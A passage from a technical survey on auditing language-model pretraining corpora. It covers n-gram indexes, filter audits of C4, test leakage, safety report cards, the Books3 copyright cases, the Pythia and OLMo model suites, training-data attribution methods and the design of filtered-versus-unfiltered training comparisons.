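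A small sample can reveal more if researchers look for repeated phrases in it. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* describes a method that trains a tokenizer on the sample. The tokenizer merges characters that often occur together, so a spam phrase repeated across many pages becomes a token of its own, and an auditor can spot it in the list of tokens. The method revealed polluted text across 11 open Chinese corpora, though some were far more polluted than others. Six Chinese Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026 were highly polluted, and the kind of pollution changed over time.

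Elazar and colleagues examined ten whole corpora, which together contain more than 35 terabytes of text. Their counting program splits a corpus into parts, counts the same thing in each and adds up the results. There are too many possible long phrases to hold in memory, so the program stores a hash of each phrase and occasionally counts two different phrases as the same one. A separate search engine finds the documents that contain a given word or phrase. Developers at Ai2 used the work to find bugs in the deduplication code for Dolma while they were building the corpus.

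For exact phrases of any length, researchers use an n-gram index. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Counting them all in advance is impractical, since a table of every five-token sequence in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and longer sequences would need far more. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoided the table by using a suffix array, an old data structure that works like the index of a book. The word "banana" shows how:

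1. List the text from every starting position to the end: banana, anana, nana, ana, na, a.
2. Sort the list alphabetically (a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana) and store only the starting positions.
3. To count "ana", find the first and last entries that begin with it. Sorting has put them next to each other, in second and third place, so "ana" occurs twice.

A program finds each end of the range by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the answer, and repeating. Searching a list of 5 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. Liu and colleagues indexed C4, the Pile, Dolma and the first RedPajama corpus, 5 trillion tokens in all. On RedPajama, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average and needs no graphics processor.

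The index takes up 7 bytes per token, several times the space of the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed it to 44 per cent of the text's size by storing only every 32nd position and working out the others when needed. Searches then took seconds rather than milliseconds, but the smaller index let them cover 46 terabytes, including DCLM-Baseline and three Common Crawl releases from 2025. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index of FineWeb intended for finding problematic content.

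These indexes find only exact strings, and Xu and colleagues' version is also case-sensitive. A search for "nerve agent" would miss a page that uses only a chemical name, so an n-gram count of zero doesn't show that the corpus lacks the subject.

### What the audits found

In the best-known audit of a safety filter, Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that C4's banned-word list had removed and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

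Using a dialect model, they then estimated that the list had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets and census data, so it may often mislabel web pages, but the gap is large.

The word list can't account for most of the shortage, however. African American English made up only 0.07 per cent of the finished C4. The removal rate implies that its share before the word list was applied was still only about 0.1 per cent, so restoring everything the list removed would leave a corpus with almost no African American English. Either the crawl contained very little of it, or C4's language detector and punctuation rules had already removed most of it, or the dialect model failed to recognise it.

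Longpre and colleagues measured C4 and the Pile with classifiers for toxicity, quality and personal data. The Pile's documents were on average 2.4 times as long as C4's and scored higher for quality, but contained more names, addresses and emails. The Pile's books were the longest and most readable documents and scored well for quality, but they also had the most profanity, sexual content and personal data. A well-edited novel can still include murder, sex and swearing. Length probably contributes too, because a whole book has more room for all of this material than a web page.

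The quality classifier gave low scores to code, academic papers and PubMed articles. A strict filter based on it could therefore keep violent novels and discard virology papers, the opposite of what most developers of a safety filter would want.

Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million of the Pile's documents had at least one exact copy, largely because its compilers had deliberately repeated some sources. About half of the first RedPajama corpus also consisted of duplicates. C4 had no exact duplicates, but plotting its document lengths revealed clusters of near-identical pages, such as pages from a phone-lookup site that differed only in the number.

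They also estimated that the Pile contains 19.8 million email addresses and 38 million phone numbers. To check their search patterns, they read 100 matches of each kind. In the Pile, only 43 per cent of the email matches and 65 per cent of the phone matches were genuine, compared with 100 and 94 per cent in RedPajama, so an error rate measured on one corpus can't safely be applied to another.

### Leaked test questions

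Tests for language models end up in training text when people post them online, quote them in papers or copy them into quizzes. A model can then do well by remembering the answers. To check for this, Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and searched the corpus for each one. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of its strings appeared there.

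| Test | Subject | Dirty in the Pile | Dirty in DCLM-Baseline | Dirty in a January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the matches, and it labelled 82.6 per cent of the dirty questions in DCLM-Baseline as appearing together with the correct answer. The SQuAD figure is harder to interpret because they searched for the test's reading passages. These come from Wikipedia, so some matches may just be copies of the article. Dodge and colleagues had found a similar pattern for QNLI, another test based on Wikipedia. C4 contained 53.6 per cent of the test's sentences but only 1.8 per cent of its questions.

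*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports far less leakage in DCLM. The study looked for shared runs of 13 words and removed only 161 of 36,934 test questions, including two from ARC-Challenge. It scanned at most a million documents per corpus, while DCLM-Baseline has 3 billion, which probably explains much of the difference. The measured leakage rate also depends on the matching rule. The study removed 80 HellaSwag questions, but Xu and colleagues found no dirty ones in a sample of 1,000.

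Leaked test questions could distort a filtering experiment. MMLU includes biology questions, and a biology filter might remove web pages that reproduce them. The filtered model's score would then fall partly because it hadn't seen the test's answers in training, which researchers might mistake for a loss of biological knowledge. The risk is probably smaller when the filter is unrelated to the test's subject. In *The Lexical Imprint*, removing the leaked questions changed one selection method's lead over random selection only from 3.11 to 3.16 percentage points.

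### The Data Safety Report Card

Datasheets rarely include measurements of harmful content, and each audit measures it differently. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) suggested that every new corpus come with a Data Safety Report Card, and they made a two-part card for their own training data.

Maini and colleagues show how a sample of documents is distributed on a safety scale from 0 to 5. Documents with nothing objectionable get 0, and mild swearing gets 1. Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content and brief mentions of weapons get 3. Slurs, extremist views and detailed advice that could cause harm get 4, while threats, hate speech and instructions for illegal acts get 5. They had GPT-4o-mini score a set of documents as a reference. To score more text, they used a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher of the two scores.

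The other part gives the number of harmful phrases per million tokens in each of 14 categories, such as violent crime, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Maini and colleagues listed about 50 phrases for each category and counted them with infini-gram. Anyone with an index can repeat these counts exactly, but many of the phrases are poor evidence of harm. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", and the one for weapons includes "nuclear fission", so a corpus full of prevention leaflets and physics textbooks would have high counts in both categories. The counts can also miss harmful text, since a detailed protocol for growing a pathogen might contain none of the phrases.

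The safety scores also contain errors. The combined scorer caught 95 per cent of the documents that GPT-4o-mini scored at least 1, but only 75 per cent of those that GPT-4o-mini scored at least 3. It also gave scores above 0 to many documents that GPT-4o-mini had marked as 0. One of the models that Maini and colleagues tried and rejected gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure". GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes, so agreement with it does not guarantee accuracy.

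These errors can have a big effect when harmful text is rare. If a share p of documents is harmful, the share a classifier flags is

flagged = (recall × p) + (false-positive rate × (1 − p)),

where recall is the share of harmful documents it catches and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Suppose recall is 75 per cent, the false-positive rate is 3 per cent, and 2 per cent of documents are harmful. The classifier flags 4.4 per cent, more than double the true figure, and about two-thirds of the flagged documents are harmless. In a second corpus where only 0.5 per cent are harmful, it flags 3.4 per cent. The second corpus has a quarter as much harmful text, but the report cards would look almost the same.

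Taking the higher of two scores makes this worse, because a document gets flagged if either scorer wrongly rates it as harmful. Taking the higher score suits a filter meant to miss as little harmful text as possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how much of that text a corpus contains.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a random 1.15 trillion tokens of the Dolma 3 mixture, using a classifier to score documents for harm. This took only about 579 hours of computing on Nvidia's GH200 chips. After deduplication, 4.7 per cent of documents scored 3 or more, which the paper counted as harmful. Many of the flagged documents it checked turned out to be harmless. It didn't check any documents below the cut-off, so we don't know how much harmful text the classifier missed, and the true share could be lower or higher than 4.7 per cent.

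The choice of method can matter even more than the error rate. Across the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues studied, a toxicity classifier flagged between 1 and 16.5 per cent of documents, and a list of toxic terms flagged between 0.01 and 16.6 per cent. Publishing a few hundred hand-checked documents from both sides of the cut-off would let readers correct such figures for errors.

### Books3 and the law

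Books3, which made up about 12 per cent of the Pile's text, contained 196,640 books copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Biderman and colleagues acknowledged that nearly all the books were under copyright, but believed that including them was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, demanded that The Eye, the archive that hosted the Pile, remove Books3, and it did. The official copy of the full Pile also went offline.

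Researchers can still find versions of the Pile without Books3, but these are a different baseline because they lack most of the books, which are the part of the Pile with the most toxic text and personal data. Longpre and colleagues found that leaving out books changed how often a model produced toxic text. If someone repeats an old experiment on the reduced corpus and gets a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the missing books caused the difference. Liu and colleagues' online search service was a partial substitute because it let people check whether a phrase was in the Pile without downloading the corpus, but they couldn't use it to train a new model.

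Two American rulings from June 2025 addressed training language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies for a permanent library was not. Anthropic, which had downloaded Books3 among other collections, later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models hurt the market for their books, but warned that similar training would often be illegal.

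Neither judge decided whether a research group may publish a corpus of copyrighted text for anyone to download. Publishing is probably harder to defend than training, because it gives copies of the books to anyone who asks, which training does not require. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access, and lets others do so unless the owner has opted out. It gives neither group a general right to republish the works. A developer can therefore face less legal risk by hiding a corpus than by letting outsiders inspect it.

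The Common Pile's licence requirement greatly reduces legal risk, provided the people who attached the licences had the right to do so. The corpus is a reasonable baseline for studying technical knowledge, but a poor one for studying abuse or modern fiction.

*Apertus* (2025), a fully open Swiss model, still used web text but filtered it for consent, personal data and toxicity. It skipped the toxicity filter for two web collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, on the assumption that selecting educational pages had already removed toxic text. This may be right, but it is worth checking because toxic books have received high scores for quality.

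### Should the full corpus stay open?

Audits like the one of C4's word list are the best argument for keeping full corpora open, but privacy is a serious objection. Biderman and colleagues pointed out that everything in the Pile was already public, but a corpus can preserve a page long after its owner has deleted it, and an index makes a phone number much easier to find. Developers can reduce this harm by masking contact details, as FineWeb's developers did with email addresses, and by removing people's data on request. These changes would rarely affect a filtering experiment, as long as the developers record them and number each version.

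The risk of misuse depends more on the subject. Publishing the insults that a toxicity filter removed gives an abuser very little. The documents that a biology filter removed are more worrying, because together they form a reading list for someone who wants to build a weapon. Withholding that list does little good if the corpus and the filter are both public, since anyone can recreate it by running the filter on the corpus. The full corpus can safely stay open for most research on toxic text, but for the most dangerous technical subjects, developers may have to restrict either the filter or the documents it finds to vetted researchers, and accept that fewer people will be able to check their results.

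## Which open model suites tie behaviour to a known corpus?

A suite is a group of related models that a developer releases together, usually in several sizes. Much of the research linking a model's behaviour to its training text uses two suites, Pythia and OLMo. EleutherAI built Pythia for this purpose in 2023, and Ai2 has released successive versions of OLMo since 2024. Both come with their corpora, training code and checkpoints, so researchers can look up what a model had trained on by a given point, or change the text and repeat part of the training. Changing the text gives much stronger evidence that it caused a behaviour than looking it up does. Some methods trace a single answer to particular documents, but they make many mistakes.

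### What a suite has to include

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) sets three requirements for a model suite for scientific research. Anyone must be able to download the models and the data. All the models must train on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints that researchers can match to the text processed by that point. The models must span a wide range of sizes and otherwise differ little.

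The order of the training data matters because a corpus alone shows only what the finished model trained on. With the order and the checkpoints, researchers can work out whether a model learned to answer a question before or after it first trained on the relevant text. The code lets them restart training from a checkpoint, and the range of model sizes lets them check whether an effect grows with scale.

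No earlier suite met all three requirements. Meta's OPT had only two checkpoints for some of its models, and BLOOM, from an international research project, had eight. GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's previous suite, had at least 30, but its models were trained on slightly different datasets in different orders.

Researchers can use such a suite for observation or intervention. In an observational study, they relate an existing model's behaviour to the contents of its corpus, for example by testing whether it knows more about people the corpus mentions often. In an intervention, such as a filtering experiment, they change the text, repeat some or all of the training and compare the two models. Observation takes far less compute, but questions about frequently mentioned people may also be easier for other reasons. An intervention avoids this problem if the changed text is the only difference between the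 models.

### Pythia

Pythia originally had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI later added two smaller ones. EleutherAI trained each of the original eight once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy, for a total of 16 models. Neither version of the corpus was filtered for toxicity, although the Pile's compilers left out some sources and filtered its web pages for quality.

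Each Pythia model trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 2.1 million tokens. Training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, which gives 154 checkpoints. A researcher who sees a behaviour appear at step 65,000 can retrieve the roughly 136 billion tokens the model had trained on by then.

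The Pile contains 334 billion tokens when split with Pythia's tokenizer, and the Pythia models trained on it covered only about nine-tenths of them. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to count words in the training batches rather than in the corpus. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, and training on it makes about one and a half passes through the data.

Deduplicating the Pile brought no clear benefit on standard benchmarks, contrary to most earlier findings. Biderman and colleagues suggest this may be because the Pile's compilers had deliberately repeated sources they considered good. The models trained on the deduplicated version also saw almost half of its text twice, which makes the comparison less clean.

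EleutherAI renamed the Pythia models in January 2023, so the model now called 12B, for instance, was once 13B. In March 2023 it replaced the whole suite with models retrained using more consistent settings. Anyone repeating an early Pythia experiment has to check which version it used.

### Swapping pronouns

Biderman and colleagues tested the suite with three case studies, one of which was an intervention on the training data. For four of the deduplicated models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7 per cent) from a checkpoint. They used the same text in the same order, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21 per cent) with the same change.

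They measured the effect with WinoBias, a test in which the model picks the pronoun that fits an occupation in a sentence. A model scores 1 if it always picks the stereotyped pronoun and 0.5 if it shows no bias. The retrained models all scored lower than the originals, and the largest changed from favouring stereotypes to going against them. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, bias also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. Retraining made the models only slightly worse at a general language task.

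A fall towards 0.5 on WinoBias doesn't prove that a model has lost its associations between jobs and gender. About half of the test's occupations are stereotypically female, so a model that preferred "her" everywhere would also score around 0.5. The largest model's result is more convincing because its score fell below 0.5, which a blanket preference would not cause.

Repeating the last 7 per cent of training takes little compute, but it leaves the effects of the first 93 per cent in place. That is enough to test whether text seen late in training can shift a bias. To learn how a model would behave if it had never seen a subject, researchers have to train from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their suite of filtered and unfiltered models.

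### Memorisation and frequent numbers

In the memorisation study, Biderman and colleagues investigated whether a model is more likely to recite text it saw late in training. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They ran this test on the start of every sequence in the training data.

Biderman and colleagues found that the number of memorised sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a constant average rate. If a batch contains λ memorised sequences on average, the probability that it contains exactly n is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!. They had expected more memorised sequences towards the end of training, but a rising rate would have fitted this formula badly. Developers therefore can't stop a model from memorising private text by placing it early. Biderman and colleagues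 still suggest putting such text first, so that developers can discover the problem before they have paid for the whole run.

The third study tested whether models do better with numbers they have seen more often. The researchers asked each model to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50, with four solved examples in each prompt. They also counted how often the first number had appeared in the text the model had been trained on so far. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of these numbers and the least common tenth.

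| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap stayed small in the two smaller models, which seldom got the answers right, and became very large in the bigger ones. Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a link between frequency and accuracy. But the gap for multiplication was already around 30 points at step 39,000, so the change looks more gradual.

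This study is observational, and the most common numbers, such as small numbers and multiples of ten, are probably also the easiest to multiply. To separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty, researchers would have to make some hard numbers more common in the corpus and retrain the model.

### How much varies by chance

EleutherAI trained each Pythia model only once, so researchers could not tell how much of a result was due to chance. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They gave each run a different random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training text, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints.

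Accuracy was similar across runs, but the models often gave different answers to the same question. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A filtered and an unfiltered model trained with different seeds could therefore differ on many questions even if the filter had no effect. Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, were outliers whose training loss had suddenly jumped.

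Models of all five sizes began to answer better than chance at about the same point, around step 1,000, after 2 billion tokens. They learned grammatical gender between steps 100 and 1,000, and developed a strong preference for male words over the same period. Scores on the gender bias tests varied widely between runs, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to the tests rather than to real differences in bias. The pronoun experiment was partly protected from such noise because both versions of each model started from the same checkpoint and were trained on data in the same order.

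### OLMo

Pythia no longer closely reflects how developers train models. Its training used only 300 billion tokens and included no midtraining or post-training. OLMo includes these later stages and uses far more text.

*OLMo* (2024) describes the first OLMo release, which had one model with 1 billion parameters and four variants with 7 billion, all trained on at least 2 trillion tokens from Dolma. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 released the data, code, checkpoints and training logs for both generations.

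*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why a known corpus helps even when researchers don't retrain a model. The study tested whether models can follow a story in which a character believes something false. The researchers chose OLMo 2 for closer analysis because they could confirm that the test stories were absent from its training data. The model did better than chance only after it had processed about 12.5 per cent of that data. If the corpus had been closed, the improvement might have been due to the model seeing the test stories during training.

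Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each stage of training has its own corpus.

| Stage | Corpus | Tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | Up to 5.9 trillion | Web pages, academic PDFs, code |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning |
| Long-context training | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) | Long documents, especially academic PDFs |
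| Post-training | Dolci | Varies by model | Example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, problems for reinforcement learning |

Ai2 deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining mix, so the finished base model has already been trained on examples of some of what an assistant does. Researchers who want a model without this training can use a checkpoint from the end of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 did two midtraining runs in parallel and merged the results. The final parameters therefore don't come from a single sequence of text, which makes them harder to connect to a training order than Pythia's.

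One branch, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, rewarding answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* notes that earlier research of this kind used models whose training data was undisclosed. If the midtraining text contains a test's questions, random rewards can raise the score about as much as correct rewards. Ai2 therefore removed problems that overlapped with the earlier training data.

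Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most university groups can't afford to repeat the whole run, so they depend on Ai2's checkpoints and smaller sample corpora. Ai2 released an update, Olmo 3.1, in December 2025.

In March 2026, Ai2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters that combines a transformer's attention with recurrent layers. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes code for training the next generation of Olmo models. The code can handle models in the trillion-parameter range. As of November 2026, Ai2 had not announced Olmo 4.

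### Other fully open models

K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, has 70 billion parameters, more than Olmo 3. Its instruction-following version scores higher than Olmo 3.1's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a test of graduate-level science, 64.0 to 57.5 per cent, but slightly lower on most of the mathematics tests that *Olmo 3* reports. Apertus also has a 70-billion-parameter version and covers far more languages. Marin, a project led from Stanford, publishes its experiments while they are under way, including the failures. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters, so researchers can run it on modest hardware.

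NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* describes a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. NVIDIA calls it fully open, with weights, datasets and recipes available. Researchers should still check how much of the training text such a release includes. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla reviewed 16 notable open releases in September 2026 and found that none met the Open Source Initiative's requirement for a complete data recipe.

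None of these fully replaces Pythia. Most come in only one or two sizes, and their developers chose the training data to make the models capable rather than easy to compare.

### Matching an answer to the corpus with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that highlights passages of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter assistant, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, totalling 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining, midtraining and post-training.

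1. The program splits the answer into tokens. Starting from each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. A run can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and the program drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. It looks for runs that are long and unusual. To do this it multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens in the training data, and keeps the runs with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5 per cent of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 runs for an answer of 458 tokens.
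3. For each run it retrieves up to ten passages that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The query is the user's question together with the whole answer.

The first step uses infini-gram's alphabetical index, because scanning the corpus for every possible run would take far too long. For each word, the program takes the text from that word to the end of the answer and finds where it would belong in the index, since the full text is almost never there. The longest match must be at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries, so each word needs only one search. The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

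*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a model's short biography of Celine Dion as an example. One run of words that matches the training data is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". The first run stops at the year because no training document continues that exact wording with the name of the contest. The model may have combined a familiar sentence opening with a fact from elsewhere.

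Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the answer, or even evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the same fact from thousands of other documents that word it differently, so removing the matching one might change nothing. A document that strongly influenced the answer might also share no long phrase with it. The matches are often only loosely relevant. GPT-4o gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

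The search can also miss copied text that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because every new name broke the match.

OLMoTrace is most useful for checking whether a phrase was in the training data, and at which stage. In one case, OLMo correctly solved a 2024 mathematics competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. A search of only the pretraining corpus would have missed that line.

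### Estimating which documents mattered

Data attribution methods try to estimate a document's effect on a model's output, whether or not they share any words. The ideal measurement would compare two models:

effect of document z on output y = log p(y | model trained on all documents) − log p(y | model trained on all documents except z).

A corpus with a billion documents would require a billion extra training runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even the usual approximation takes hundreds of runs.

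Cheaper methods use gradients. A document's gradient lists how each parameter would have to change to make the document more or less probable. If the gradients of a document and an output point in similar directions, training on the document should also have made the output more probable. A method called Grad-Sim measures the cosine of the angle between the two. Influence functions also take into account how the training loss curves around the current parameters:

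influence of z on y ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where g is a gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a language model researchers have to approximate it.

DATE-LM is a benchmark for these methods. In one task, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well each method could find them. In a harder version, they added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows some results, averaged over three sets of unsafe examples. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score below 0.01. The last three methods used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

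| Method | How it works | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Rep-Sim | Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Attribution by gradients | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Sim | Attribution by gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |

Gradient methods often confused refusals with compliance, presumably because both discuss the same harmful request. Using these methods to clean a corpus might therefore remove the examples that teach a model to refuse. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining did make the model safer, but a classifier is better if the aim is only to find harmful text.

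Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, to stop methods from succeeding by matching words. With Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, LESS placed 50 per cent of the relevant documents among its top 50, compared with 30.5 per cent for BM25. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, Grad-Sim and the simpler Rep-Sim scored almost the same, at 62.6 and 62.5 per cent.

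Grad-Sim's extra computation was hard to justify for choosing pretraining text. It needed about 11 times as much computation as random selection, while a classifier for educational value needed only 7 per cent more. After 30,000 steps, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 49.8 per cent on seven tests when the additional text was random, 50.3 per cent when it was chosen by Grad-Sim and 50.6 per cent when it was chosen by the classifier.

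### Attribution across a pretraining corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al.) found that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer. Some influential documents only reinforce general expectations, such as which names are common. As models get larger and train on more text, the most influential documents more often state the fact itself.

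The pretraining text that most influences a model's reasoning may not contain the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined 2.5 billion pretraining tokens for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential documents. For simple mathematics, the influential documents tended to show how to do a similar calculation. A filter that removes only the answers to dangerous questions could therefore leave a model able to work out some of those answers.

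The influence of a training example can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example which helps a model at one stage may hurt it at another, and confirmed this in a small artificial model. An estimate from the final checkpoint alone could miss this reversal, which is another reason to release earlier checkpoints.

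*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the smaller Olmo 3 model to study which kinds of text support social reasoning, such as guessing how someone will feel. An earlier version, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), explains that scores for single documents were too noisy, so the researchers added them up by category. They sampled 5.68 million documents from 576 categories. Social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other dialogue-heavy text, while knowledge of social science depended more on technical and explanatory writing.

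The Georgia Tech team then tested the result by making the model unlearn the literary documents with the highest influence scores. Its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. The random documents are an important control because unlearning any text can damage a model. Unlearning only approximates training without the documents, since it changes a finished model that may keep traces of them.

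## How is a fair comparison between filtered and unfiltered training set up?

A filter aimed at one subject also removes harmless text, changes the mix of topics and leaves less training data. Two models can also differ by chance, even when their corpora are equivalent. A careful experiment therefore keeps the amount of training equal, adds a third model whose corpus has had the same amount of text removed at random, and repeats each run with different seeds. Studies of safety filters usually match the amount of training but rarely do the rest, mainly because pretraining is so expensive.

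### The comparison as a formula

effect of filtering = B(model trained on D − F + R) − B(model trained on D)

D is the corpus before the filter under study removes anything. F is everything the filter removes, which may differ a lot from what the researchers wanted to remove. R is the text that replaces F, and it can be empty. B is a measured behaviour, such as the percentage of virology questions a model answers correctly. If the unfiltered model scores 50 per cent and the filtered one 35, the effect of filtering is −15 percentage points. Everything else about training, including model size and learning rate, should be the same for both models.

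Linguists use the same design. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls it Filtered Corpus Training, a comparison of "otherwise identical learners". One experiment removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet are here", then tested whether the model could still choose the right verb form in such sentences. A small effect from filtering would suggest that the model had learned the rule from other sentences. A near-zero effect in a safety experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may have learned nothing relevant from the removed text, or may have learned the same thing from the remaining text.

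*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) trained pairs of models that were bit-for-bit identical up to step 199, after which their training data differed by a single passage of 194 tokens. Matching hashes of the parameters on two machines confirmed that nothing else had changed. Filtering a corpus can't isolate a change nearly this strictly, because dropping a document usually moves the later ones to different places in the training order, so even two runs with the same seed no longer process the same batches.

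### Keeping the amount of training equal

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a blocklist of AI-related terms left 453.5 billion of 500 billion pretraining tokens. They filled the gap by drawing documents at random from the text that remained:

- 500 − 453.5 = 46.5 billion tokens read again
- 500 ÷ 453.5 ≈ 1.10 passes through the remaining text

Sampling with replacement meant that some documents came up more than once. If every document had the same chance of being drawn, the model trained on about 90 per cent of the sampled documents once, 9 per cent twice and 0.5 per cent three or more times. This is less repetition than Pythia's deduplicated models had, and far less than developers have used successfully, so it is unlikely to explain a large difference between the two models. Repetition would be a bigger concern if a filter removed half the corpus, because the model would then have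 to train on everything left twice.

The table compares this with two other ways of handling the same gap.

| What happens to the gap | Tokens trained on | Different tokens | What else differs from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops early | 453.5 billion | 453.5 billion | 9.3% less training |
| The model rereads remaining text | 500 billion | 453.5 billion | About a tenth of the remaining text is repeated |
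| New text fills it | 500 billion | 500 billion | 46.5 billion tokens that the baseline never had |

Stopping early is the worst of these, because a filtered model could do badly just from having less training. If the developers had planned the learning rate for 500 billion tokens, training would also end before the rate had fallen as far as it should.

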